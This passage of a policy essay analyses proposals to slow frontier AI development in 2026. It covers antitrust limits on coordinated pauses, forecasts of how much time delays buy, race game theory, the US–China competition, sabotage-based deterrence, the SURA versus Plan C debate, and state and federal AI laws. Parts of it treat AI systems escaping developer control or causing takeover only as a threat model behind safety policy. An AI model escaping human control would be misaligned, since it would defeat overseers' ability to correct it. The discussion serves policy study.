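American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit supply, and an agreement to improve products more slowly could fall under that ban. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press article "Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown" (September 2026) describes the suit.

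The suit looks weak if it depends only on those public statements. Courts usually want evidence that competitors agreed, not that they held similar views, and the law largely protects companies that jointly ask the government for new rules. But the legal risk grows as coordination becomes more specific. If the companies privately agreed on a common waiting period, they would have made the kind of agreement that Amodei's second step calls for, and the subscribers would have a much better case.

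A safety motive might not protect them under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court rejected that defence.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's "AI & Antitrust" (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Congress could avoid much of the difficulty by imposing the same waiting period on every frontier company, since none of them would then need an agreement with its rivals.

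### Slowing down in order to go faster

Some accelerationists have their own reason to accept a slower pace. Rao adapts a military saying about moving under pressure: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." Someone who wants as much progress as possible should care about the total over many years, and a serious accident could stop development for a long time.

If AI development at full speed led to an accident, and governments then halted it for three of the next ten years, companies would make seven years' worth of progress in that decade. At 85% of full speed without an accident, they would make eight and a half. Nuclear power is a precedent. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, Italians voted against it in a referendum, and by 1990 Italy had closed its last reactors. On a much smaller scale, OpenAI paused its training after the July incident.

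This argument does not depend on a risk of human extinction, and its goal is speed. It assumes that slower development makes accidents less likely and that an accident would provoke a long halt. Verdon would reject the first assumption because he expects competition among many AI systems to keep people safer than central control would. If governments responded to an accident with only a few weeks of caution, full speed would still produce more progress.

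### How much time the delays buy

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland writes that the forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though they think the true figure is slightly higher.

They simulate AI progress, with better models speeding up the research that produces the next ones, and compare when the simulation reaches certain milestones with and without a delay. Because many inputs are uncertain, they consider a wide range of values and report the median difference. The difference is small because Anthropic postponed a training run without stopping its research. If researchers find better methods during the six weeks, the run starts later but produces a stronger model, which makes up for most of the lost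 time.

The estimate measures only how long dangerous capabilities are delayed. Anthropic wanted the six weeks mainly for security and alignment work, which could be valuable even if the capabilities arrived no later. The estimate also depends on the forecasters' assumptions about how research progress speeds up further research. If large training runs matter more than they assume, and new methods matter less, the delay would be longer.

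Waiting periods do better in the simulation because they apply to every new model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes another option, a cap on the share of a company's computing power that goes to making models more capable. Companies would disclose how they divide their computing power, and independent auditors would check the figures. In one example, the capped share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Auditors can measure computing power, but officials judging whether a model is safe enough must rely on a science of risk that is still poor.

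| Measure | Status | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Postponing one training run by six weeks | Anthropic has adopted it | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before a new model helps to improve later ones | Anthropic is adopting it as an experiment | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60 to 90-day wait for every improved model, from January 2027 | Amodei proposes a wait of this length as law | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
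| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | Larsen and Dean propose it | About a year to the rapid growth that begins once AI improves itself |

The figures for the 14-day wait are based on the assumption that it stays in force throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, which is more than Anthropic has promised.

Lifland welcomes Anthropic's steps but considers them far too small. Amodei writes that "with the right choices" the risks can become very small. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slower progress, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligence. Larsen and Dean hope to gain a year but expect that it would probably not prevent an AI takeover, so they would use it to prepare a halt or a longer slowdown such as Plan A.

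Anthropic has also done less than it would take to gain the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Even the 60 to 90-day wait would provide only a few months. Amodei also warns, in a passage that Berkowitz quotes, that if democracies slow down by more than their companies' lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would need about six months to catch up. If they are right, American companies can gain the year or two that Amodei wants only if China also slows down, export controls lengthen the lead, or the American companies let Chinese ones overtake them.

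## The argument that careful developers must stay ahead of rivals

Amodei would slow American AI companies only as far as their lead over China allows, because he thinks it matters who builds the most powerful AI first. In a passage that Lifland quotes, he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". People who disagree with him about regulation, and even about whether AI is dangerous, reason in much the same way:

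1. Somebody will soon build very powerful and possibly dangerous AI, whatever we do.
2. Whoever builds it first will have great influence over what happens next.
3. We are more careful than our rivals, or more democratic.
4. We should therefore build it before they do.

Altman made this argument to Musk in May 2015, in an email that became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The two men helped found OpenAI that December. Amodei and several colleagues left about five years later, partly over safety, and founded Anthropic. Musk, who had also fallen out with OpenAI, started xAI in 2023, making it the third new competitor founded by people who thought the wrong company was ahead.

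Accelerationists care less about which developer is more careful. Verdon tells every competitor to "accelerate or die", and other accelerationists want America to beat China.

Even if the first three claims are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a careful company that joins a race also changes it. Suppose a careless company working alone has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. A careful company then joins the race, with a 20% chance of causing one if it wins. The careless company takes less care in order to keep up, which raises its own risk to 40% if it wins. If each is equally likely to win, the overall risk is still 30%. The careful company lowers the risk only if it wins more than half the time or makes its rival more careful. Anthropic may have made its rivals more careful. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long criticism of the company, grants that it has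 probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

### The race as a game

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to race or slow down. The table gives A's payoffs under three assumptions about what winning is worth. Higher numbers are better, and B's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

| What the developers do | Winning is best | Winning is risky | Any race is fatal |
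|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A races, B slows down | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A slows down, B races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If winning is the best outcome for each developer, they face a prisoner's dilemma. If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. A therefore does better by racing in either case, and so does B, so both race and get 1, although both would have had 3 if they had slowed down. Inspections alone can't solve this, because A would race even if it could see that B had slowed down. To slow down, A would have to face a penalty for racing worth more than 1, or a credible threat that B would start racing again as soon as it caught A cheating.

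If winning is risky because a system built in a hurry may escape its developer's control, developers A and B have a coordination problem. Each would rather slow down if the other does, and races only for fear of being left behind. Suppose A's payoff is 3 if both slow down, 2 if only B does, 1 if neither does and 0 if only A does. If *p* is the probability, in A's view, that B will slow down, A expects 3*p* from slowing down and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing, so it should slow down if *p* is above one half. Inspections can solve this problem without penalties if they make each developer confident enough that the other will slow down.

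Yudkowsky and Soares believe that any race to superintelligence is fatal. If they are right, a careful developer has nothing to gain by racing, even when a rival is certain to race, so it may as well stop alone.

People who argue about whether China would keep an agreement often also disagree about how much the winner of a race would gain. Anthropic has treated the race as a coordination problem. According to a news story reposted as *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development*, the company wrote in June 2026 that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped. It wanted companies in several countries, especially America and China, to stop together under rules that everyone could verify.

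### America's race with China

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for an American victory in the AI race in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024 after OpenAI dismissed him. He expected AI to match human researchers by about 2027 and then improve itself into superintelligence within roughly a year. He compared the military advantage this would bring to the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with far better technology defeated Iraq's large army in a hundred hours of ground fighting. He argued that a dictatorship with such an advantage might never lose power.

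Aschenbrenner also argued that a lead makes AI safer. With a two-year lead, America could spend some of that time on alignment instead of rushing through the most dangerous period, as it would have to with a lead of only two months. He therefore wanted AI companies to guard their secrets much better, since a country that stole a model's weights would catch up at once. He thought a treaty was unrealistic, because a country that broke it could pull ahead within months.

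These arguments are hard to combine. A government that believes a few months could decide who dominates the world will be reluctant to spend any of them on safety. China's leaders can also read the essays, and anyone there who believes them has a strong reason to hurry.

Huang, the head of Nvidia, came out against slowing down two days before Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026. Neither Trump's government nor China's took up the idea. Parekh (2026) summed up their response in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* as "Washington and Beijing pass". Huang later lost his post, but Trump intervened in November to have him reinstated, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196*. When both governments decline to slow down, each has less reason to expect restraint from the other, and in a coordination problem that alone can keep both racing.

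America has a large lead in computing power. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei, its best-known AI chipmaker, makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and Huawei's best ones use more energy to do the same work.

The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the best American models by some months. This may overstate the gap, since Chinese companies don't release the weights of all their best models. Alibaba, for example, has kept the weights of some of its Max models private.

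A big advantage in chips produces such a small lead partly because followers can copy. They read published research and can train their models on the answers that leading models give, a method called distillation. If Chinese companies depend heavily on copying, their progress speeds up and slows down with America's. An American slowdown would then shrink America's lead less than if both countries worked independently.

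Computing power may matter more once AI systems do most of the research, because a country with more chips can run more of these systems, and its lead could grow quickly. That would strengthen the case for racing, though it would also give China more reason to interfere before it fell too far behind.

A lead can also protect people from misuse, because a company that finds a weakness first can tell defenders before criminals or hostile governments find it. In early December 2026, three American government agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, and eight technology companies joined the government in urging a rapid switch to stronger encryption. Mowshowitz (2026), who opposes racing, nevertheless warned in *AI #197* that new AI abilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if American companies with closed models did not have a large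 lead.

Even so, a lead of months is too short for what many safety researchers want to do. America's lead over China is "nowhere near" as long as the slowdown Lifland thinks is necessary. If he is right, America can't gain enough time by racing and has to negotiate for it.

American and Chinese officials have at least discussed the risks of AI, at a meeting in Geneva in May 2024. That November Joe Biden, then the American president, and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2025 China proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI.

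None of this requires either country to slow down. But the agreement on nuclear weapons suggests that each government considers some uses of AI too dangerous even in its own hands, which would make their situation closer to the coordination problem than to the prisoner's dilemma.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) raises a different objection to racing, that rivals may not let anyone win. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's work on AI. They argue that if one country seemed about to gain control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with covert cyberattacks on a training run and, if those failed, bomb the data centres.

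Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already roughly describes relations between the great powers. They oppose a crash American programme to build superintelligence because China would notice and respond. To keep deterrence stable, they want governments to make clear what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities, and perhaps allow inspections. They still want America to compete in AI, for instance by making more of its own chips.

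The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect. A country retaliates for a nuclear attack after an unmistakable event, but it would have to sabotage an AI project before it succeeds, on uncertain evidence. From outside, a training run that leads to superintelligence may look like any other. A government may therefore wait too long for proof, or attack a harmless project and start a war between nuclear powers.

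Sabotage may also cause only a short delay. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. An AI company could keep copies of its model's weights elsewhere, and bombing its data centers would not destroy its ideas for better algorithms.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could reply that even an imperfect threat is enough if it makes a rush to superintelligence look like a bad bet, and that the largest data centres are expensive, easy to find and hard to defend. That is reasonable as long as progress depends on a few enormous sites. But the threat wouldn't prevent a slower race in which two countries advanced side by side, with neither ever far enough ahead to provoke an attack.

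### Scott Alexander's Plan C

In the autumn of 2026, people who already agreed that AI might kill everyone began to argue about whether careful companies should race. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander started the dispute with *Against SURA* (2026), a post on LessWrong. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", and he used it for three demands:

- AI companies that take alignment seriously should stop, even if they expect others to keep racing.
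- Employees who take it seriously should resign, whether they work on safety or on making models more capable.
- Countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect other countries to carry on.

Alexander most wants a worldwide pause. He calls every proposal for one "Plan A", including the AI Futures Project's plan of the same name. His "Plan C" is that, if no such pause happens, the companies that take alignment seriously would try to stay ahead of the rest and use their lead to work on safety, ideally after agreeing among themselves to pause. They would then release their AI "at the last possible moment" before a careless company released its own.

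Alexander thinks SURA would wreck this fallback because only the careful companies and employees would listen. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the rest of Alexander's argument in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*: a worldwide pause probably won't happen, so Plan C worked in a large share of the futures in which humanity survives.

Whether this is right depends largely on how likely Plan C is to work. Assume for simplicity that a worldwide pause would certainly save everyone, and that it has a 10% chance of happening. If Plan C works half the time, humanity's chance of survival is 10% + 90% × 50%, or 55%. Suppose a campaign for SURA doubles the chance of a pause to 20% but cuts Plan C's success rate by a fifth, to 40%. The chance of survival falls to 52%, and Alexander is right. But if Plan C works only 10% of the time, the same campaign raises the chance of survival from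 19% to about 26%.

Decker (2026) supports Alexander in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by Mechanize, a company that wants to fully automate the economy. Decker argues that safety is expensive because companies must pay for extra monitoring and delay work when something looks risky. A company can afford this only if it has a lead and some market power. He thinks that if the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. But he also believes that for at least three years, AI will have no realistic way to kill everyone. If so, it matters less who is ahead today, since a company that paused would have time to recover its lead.

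### Buterin's objections

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) calls Alexander one of his heroes and says he has only medium confidence in his own argument. He first describes Plan C as one in which "the good AI companies accelerate as fast as they can" and work on safety afterwards, which leaves out the pause that Alexander wants careful companies to agree on. Buterin includes the pause in a later summary, but he still presents Plan C as Alexander's preferred plan, when it is a fallback.

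Buterin's main objection applies to either description. He believes people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. In an old essay Buterin admires, Alexander distinguished weapons that work equally well for good and bad people, such as violence, from those that favour the good, such as logical debate. Buterin thinks racing is the first kind of weapon. Anyone who believes they are the good side can use Plan C's reasoning, and nearly everyone does. He compares the plan with a jingoistic post by an American technology entrepreneur and concludes that they differ in tone but are basically the same.

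He is right that sincerity proves very little. A Chinese company could honestly believe it was more careful than its American rivals and race for that reason. But some companies can be more careful than others, and outsiders can sometimes check. CA23, for example, considers Anthropic's models obviously better aligned in everyday use than OpenAI's, despite thinking Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed.

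Alexander answered Buterin with comparisons, which Pace (2026) quotes at length in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. Alexander thinks war is evil, but he wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender or its soldiers to desert. He would welcome a treaty that abolished nuclear weapons, but doesn't think one country should give up all its own while its enemies keep theirs. He accepts that careful companies might fail to agree on a pause, but rejects the idea that the better side should then give up.

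In one of Pace's comparisons, drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens decides to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. A government that stopped the cartels would arrest the citizens as well. In another, firing more than a hundred nuclear weapons would end all human life, and a country starts stockpiling them to get ahead of a worse country.

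Alexander and Pace are partly giving advice to different people. Pace's first examples involve a government strong enough to stop both sides, while no one above Ukraine can make both armies go home. They also make different assumptions about the danger of winning. A Ukrainian victory wouldn't endanger humanity, but the country in Pace's comparison could cause extinction with its own weapons. If a careful company's superintelligence is nearly as likely to kill everyone as a careless one's, Pace's comparison is better.

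### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Geoffrey Irving, an alignment researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause, and describes a better one in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026). A leading company would announce that it had stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps also its smaller experiments aimed at making models more capable. It would keep the affected staff and move them to alignment and to improving its products. If other companies didn't follow, it would resume training.

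Irving argues that persuading a company to pause only if others do is no easier than persuading it to pause by itself, because a conditional pause would require the company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals intended, which companies rarely do. A company that pauses by itself can also define the pause to suit its own teams, then adjust the definition as others join.

Lifland recommends an American pause, which would work similarly between countries. He wants it partly to show China that America is serious.

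If AI companies face a coordination problem, such a pause could work by showing rivals a reason to expect restraint. If they face a prisoner's dilemma, the pause would fail, but the company would lose only the time it spent paused. The company could then resume and still carry out Plan C, so Irving's plan avoids much of Alexander's criticism.

Mowshowitz replied to Alexander a day before Irving did. He agrees that a worldwide pause is unlikely and calls this Alexander's strongest point, but he thinks the two plans compete less than Alexander supposes. When employees resign from a company and explain why, for instance, they may draw public attention to the danger and also push the colleagues who stay to take it more seriously. Mowshowitz accepts that SURA could damage Plan C if all careful people followed it to the letter, but he expects reasonable versions to do more good than harm. He also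 puts the burden of proof on anyone who helps build something that might kill everyone, whatever their competitors are doing.

### What each side would have to show

People who want careful companies to stay ahead would have to show that the lead will be long enough for the planned safety work. CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month for it. A joint pause would give the participating companies much more time, because they would only have to worry about the nearest company outside it. If every leading American company joined, they might have about six months, which is how long Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would need to catch up.

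People who make this argument would also have to show that the leader would stop, even if stopping could cost it billions of dollars in sales. A company could make this more believable by naming in advance the AI abilities that would lead it to pause, and by letting embedded evaluators report whether it did pause.

People who want careful companies to stop alone have to show either that others would follow or that a careless company's AI would be hardly more dangerous than a careful one's. The failure of the 2023 letter suggests that others would not follow, but no leading company had stopped first, and people inside the companies were much less worried then. A month-long pause on Irving's terms would be a better test. A company that would lose its lead by pausing for a month does not have a long enough lead for Plan C.

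## Whether regulators can be trusted

A company that pauses alone may lose its lead, but a government can make every company in the country slow down together. Many technology advocates oppose giving governments this power, even if they accept that AI carries risks. They have four reasons:

1. Officials know too little about AI to write good rules.
2. Voters blame officials for the harm they allow, but rarely for the benefits they block.
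3. Large companies bend regulation in their own favour.
4. Governments abuse the powers they gain.

Someone can accept one of these arguments and reject the others. The arguments also partly conflict, because a regulator captured by large companies would be lenient with those companies, while one that feared blame would be too strict with everyone.

### What officials don't know

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners can't gather what millions of people know, and his argument also applies to regulators. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei agrees that regulators often lack the information they need. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma: people can't foresee a technology's effects while it is new, and by the time they can, the technology is hard to control.

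His evidence comes from Anthropic's own safety policy. He says that if a company writes a fixed list of requirements for future models, those that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. A company can rewrite its policy when it notices this, but a legislature may take years to correct a law.

Anthropic therefore concentrated on laws that required disclosure. Amodei now thinks the risks are definite enough to test for, especially since Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in April 2026, proved very good at finding weaknesses in software. Officials' ignorance is a good reason to gather information before writing detailed rules, but a weaker reason to leave decisions to companies, because the company in Amodei's own example failed to predict what would matter.

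### Blame without credit

Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 lives but kill 100 people through side effects. The families of the 100 would know whom to blame, but few of the 1,000 would know that the regulator's approval had saved them. An official who gets full blame for each death but only a twentieth of the credit for each life saved would reject the drug, because 100 deaths would outweigh the equivalent of 50 lives saved.

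Andreessen applies this reasoning to all technology. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) summarises his warning that people who concentrate on harms may miss breakthroughs as important as electricity and vaccines. Amodei has a similar complaint about medicine. American or European approval of a drug typically takes seven or eight years, partly because regulators assume that most candidates will fail. He expects AI to produce many more drugs, and better ones, and wants regulators to decide now when they would accept a computer simulation in place of an animal test. He wants faster approval for medicines that frontier models help discover, though he also wants stricter rules for the models themselves.

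The bias towards strictness is probably weaker for AI than for medicines, because officials can also expect blame for being too cautious about AI. Just Security reported that in May 2026 Trump withdrew a draft executive order on AI hours before he was due to sign it, over concerns that it would slow American companies in their race with China.

### Baptists and bootleggers

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) explains regulatory capture with an example economists take from Prohibition, America's ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they believed drink was ruining society, and bootleggers got rich from it by selling alcohol illegally. In the argument over AI, Andreessen's Baptists are people who sincerely fear a catastrophe, and his bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation kept out start-ups and open-source developers. He thinks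 the bootleggers usually get what they want, even when the Baptists are right about the danger.

This can happen because many of the costs of obeying a law are fixed. If lawyers and tests cost $2 million a year, that is 20% of revenue for a start-up that earns $10 million, but 0.02% for a company that earns $10 billion. An AI policy specialist at Andreessen Horowitz, who previously spent more than eight years at Meta, made this point in an interview with Lawfare. A large company may therefore welcome a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its smaller rivals a larger share of their revenue. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) accuse dominant companies of using regulation in this way to hold back start-ups, which they call "Little Tech".

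Andreessen's main example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis. He says its supporters wanted to end the danger from banks that were "too big to fail", but that the big banks took control of the reform and are now much larger. The biggest banks did grow, though partly through mergers in 2008, before the law existed. The sharp fall in the number of new banks after 2010 fits his theory better. Yet the Federal Reserve economists Adams and Gramlich estimated that at least three-quarters of that fall would have happened without any change in regulation, because interest rates were low and the economy was weak.

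Large and small companies don't always oppose each other in the way Andreessen and Horowitz suggest. Four months after they published their agenda, their firm issued a joint statement with Microsoft. In *AI for startups* (2024), Microsoft presented its huge investments in computing as a platform that start-ups could use. A writer at Tech Policy Press calls the agenda a defence of the firm's own investments against agencies that punish fraud. That may be so, but an argument can serve someone's interests and still be correct, and this also applies to the opponents Andreessen calls bootleggers. Legislators can also address much of the agenda's argument by exempting small companies.

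### Powers that governments abuse

Andreessen and Horowitz also accuse American agencies of using investigations, prosecutions and threats to hinder blockchain companies, and of pressing banks to drop start-ups that officials disliked. An official who can approve or reject a product can attach other conditions to approval, such as the company's political loyalty or what its chatbot tells users about the president. The company may quietly comply if a delay would cost it more.

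Giving officials more expertise wouldn't stop them from using threats to control AI companies, and might make those threats more effective. Exempting small companies doesn't help either, because the rules would still cover the companies with the most capable models, which a government would most like to control. The usual protections are narrow powers, published standards and courts that can act quickly.

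### What happened to nuclear power

Opponents of AI regulation often cite nuclear power as a technology that excessive caution ruined. American reactors became much more expensive. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that the cost per kilowatt roughly tripled among reactors whose construction began between 1967 and 1972. In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and many of the reactors still unfinished at the time cost far more.

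New safety rules required extra materials and inspections. The rules also changed during reactor construction, so builders had to redo finished work and pay interest for longer. If a builder borrows at 10% and spends evenly, interest adds about 29% to the cost over six years and about 78% over twelve.

Safety rules explain only part of the rise in reactor construction costs. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates and colleagues, 2020) attributes more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising workers. Some of those costs may come from regulation, but the study also found that workers on recent projects were up to 13 times less productive than the industry expected. Demand for electricity grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, interest rates rose, and power companies were cancelling reactors years before Three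 Mile Island. South Korea also regulates reactor safety, but its builders repeated standard designs, and Lovering and colleagues found that construction costs there fell.

The fossil fuels that countries burned instead of using nuclear power killed many people. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear power prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. Lang (2017) estimated that it could have prevented up to 9.5 million more if reactors had kept spreading and getting cheaper as they did in the 1960s, which is a generous assumption. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) did not rely on that assumption because they studied reactors that Germany actually closed after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Coal replaced much of the lost power, and they estimated that the closures caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year. But politicians ordered those closures,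 so fearful voters bear more of the blame for the German deaths than safety regulators do.

Nuclear power supports the argument about blame, because nobody could trace a particular death from coal smoke to the cancellation of a reactor. It gives little support to the argument about capture, because the large companies that built reactors were among the losers.

### Why flying became safer and more common

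Commercial aviation grew under strict safety regulation, from about 310 million passengers in 1970 to roughly 4.5 billion in 2019. Over a similar period, flying became almost forty times safer. *Airline safety* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) puts the risk of death at one per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

The early American aviation industry wanted federal regulation because frequent crashes scared off customers. A 1926 law introduced federal licensing of pilots and certification of aircraft. In 1978 Congress ended federal control of fares and routes, which had protected established airlines from competition, but kept the safety rules. Advocates of faster AI development could ask for the same combination, with open competition on price and products and common safety rules.

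Better engines and navigation, as well as regulation, made flying safer. Aviation also gives some support to people who distrust regulators. Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large airliners, and the cost of certification is one of several barriers to a third competitor. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft better than its own staff did. Two 737 MAXs crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

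The comparison with AI is also imperfect because aviation regulators learned from crashes, each of which killed a limited number of people. Regulators can take five to nine years to certify a new type of aircraft, while AI companies release new frontier models every few months.

### The case for binding rules

Much of the harm from an AI model may fall on people who aren't the company's customers, whereas plane crashes kill an airline's own passengers. Competition therefore favours AI companies that skimp on testing. A rule that binds every company removes that advantage.

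Companies can also drop voluntary promises. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to research on aligning superintelligence, but less than a year later it disbanded the team responsible. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Amodei counts companies' freedom to adapt voluntary policies as an advantage, and it is one when a company replaces a useless test, but it also lets companies abandon useful tests.

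In June 2026 Amodei proposed regulating frontier models much as America regulates aircraft. Models trained with more than a set amount of computation would need outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model, or reverse its release, if the results showed an unacceptable risk. It could act only on those four dangers, and the law would have to protect against political favouritism. Companies would also have to guard their models' weights against theft and report serious incidents promptly.

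A government agency could carry out the tests, or the government could authorise private organisations to do so and inspect them. Private testers might know more and adapt faster than an agency. But if companies can choose their own testers, they may prefer lenient ones, as banks did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis.

At first sight, this proposal fits Andreessen's theory of bootleggers well, because the head of a leading company is asking the government to require tests that his company can easily afford. Amodei would protect small companies with a computation threshold, but that protection would weaken over time. If the price of computing fell by 30% a year, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $17 million in five years, and many more companies could afford one. Legislators would have to raise the threshold or add a test based on revenue. Either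 change would help small companies compete, but might also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

### What the state laws require

California's legislature passed the first major bill on catastrophic AI risk, SB 1047, in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. He signed a milder law, SB 53, a year later. "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026) describes New York's version, and "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes the audits Illinois has added.

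| Law | Developers covered | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Those training models with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million | Take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or similar harm, be able to shut models down, hire an outside auditor every year | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Those using more than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for those with revenue above $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
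| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Duties similar to California's, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model, and up to 30% for later violations. For any model the bill covered, the 10% maximum would have been at least $10 million. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, and New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's sales, so these fines are more likely to be too small to change a large company's behaviour than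 large enough to ruin it.

Few small companies are regulated directly. If an AI chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 28 million chip-hours and costs about $56 million. A well-funded start-up could afford that, but SB 53 would not impose its heaviest duties until the company's revenue passed $500 million.

Start-ups had a better argument against SB 1047. Many of them build products on open-weight models from larger companies, which might stop releasing the weights if they feared liability for what strangers did with them. The law would then hurt start-ups even though it didn't apply to them. None of the later laws contains SB 1047's broad duty to prevent catastrophic harm, so this danger is much smaller now.

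The lobbying over SB 1047 also fits poorly with Andreessen's theory, since he would expect large companies to welcome rules that burden their rivals. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, as did Andreessen's firm. Musk supported it. After legislators had weakened the bill, Anthropic concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but it wasn't certain. Large companies may still try to capture a law once it becomes inevitable, but most of them tried to stop this one.

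### Should Congress override the states?

Federal pre-emption means a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban that July. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't cancel a state law by himself.

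Supporters of pre-emption argue that fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow, especially for start-ups with few lawyers. This worry is reasonable for state laws on hiring software or chatbots, which can apply to businesses of any size. It is much weaker for laws on frontier models, because California, New York and Illinois place similar requirements on large companies. For example, a company that reports an incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline.

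People who think officials know too little about AI should see some value in state laws. If Illinois's audits waste money, other states can avoid copying them, whereas a mistake in a national law affects everyone. Verdon's argument that variety helps a system adapt applies to laws as well as companies. The best case for pre-emption is that a dangerous model doesn't stay in one state, and that Congress would replace state rules with a national standard at least as good. Overriding the states before Congress agrees on one would leave the companies with no binding rules on catastrophic risk.

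### How Washington took control of releases

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It required agencies to develop a secret test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, companies could give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order specified that nothing in the section on this framework authorised a mandatory licence for AI models.

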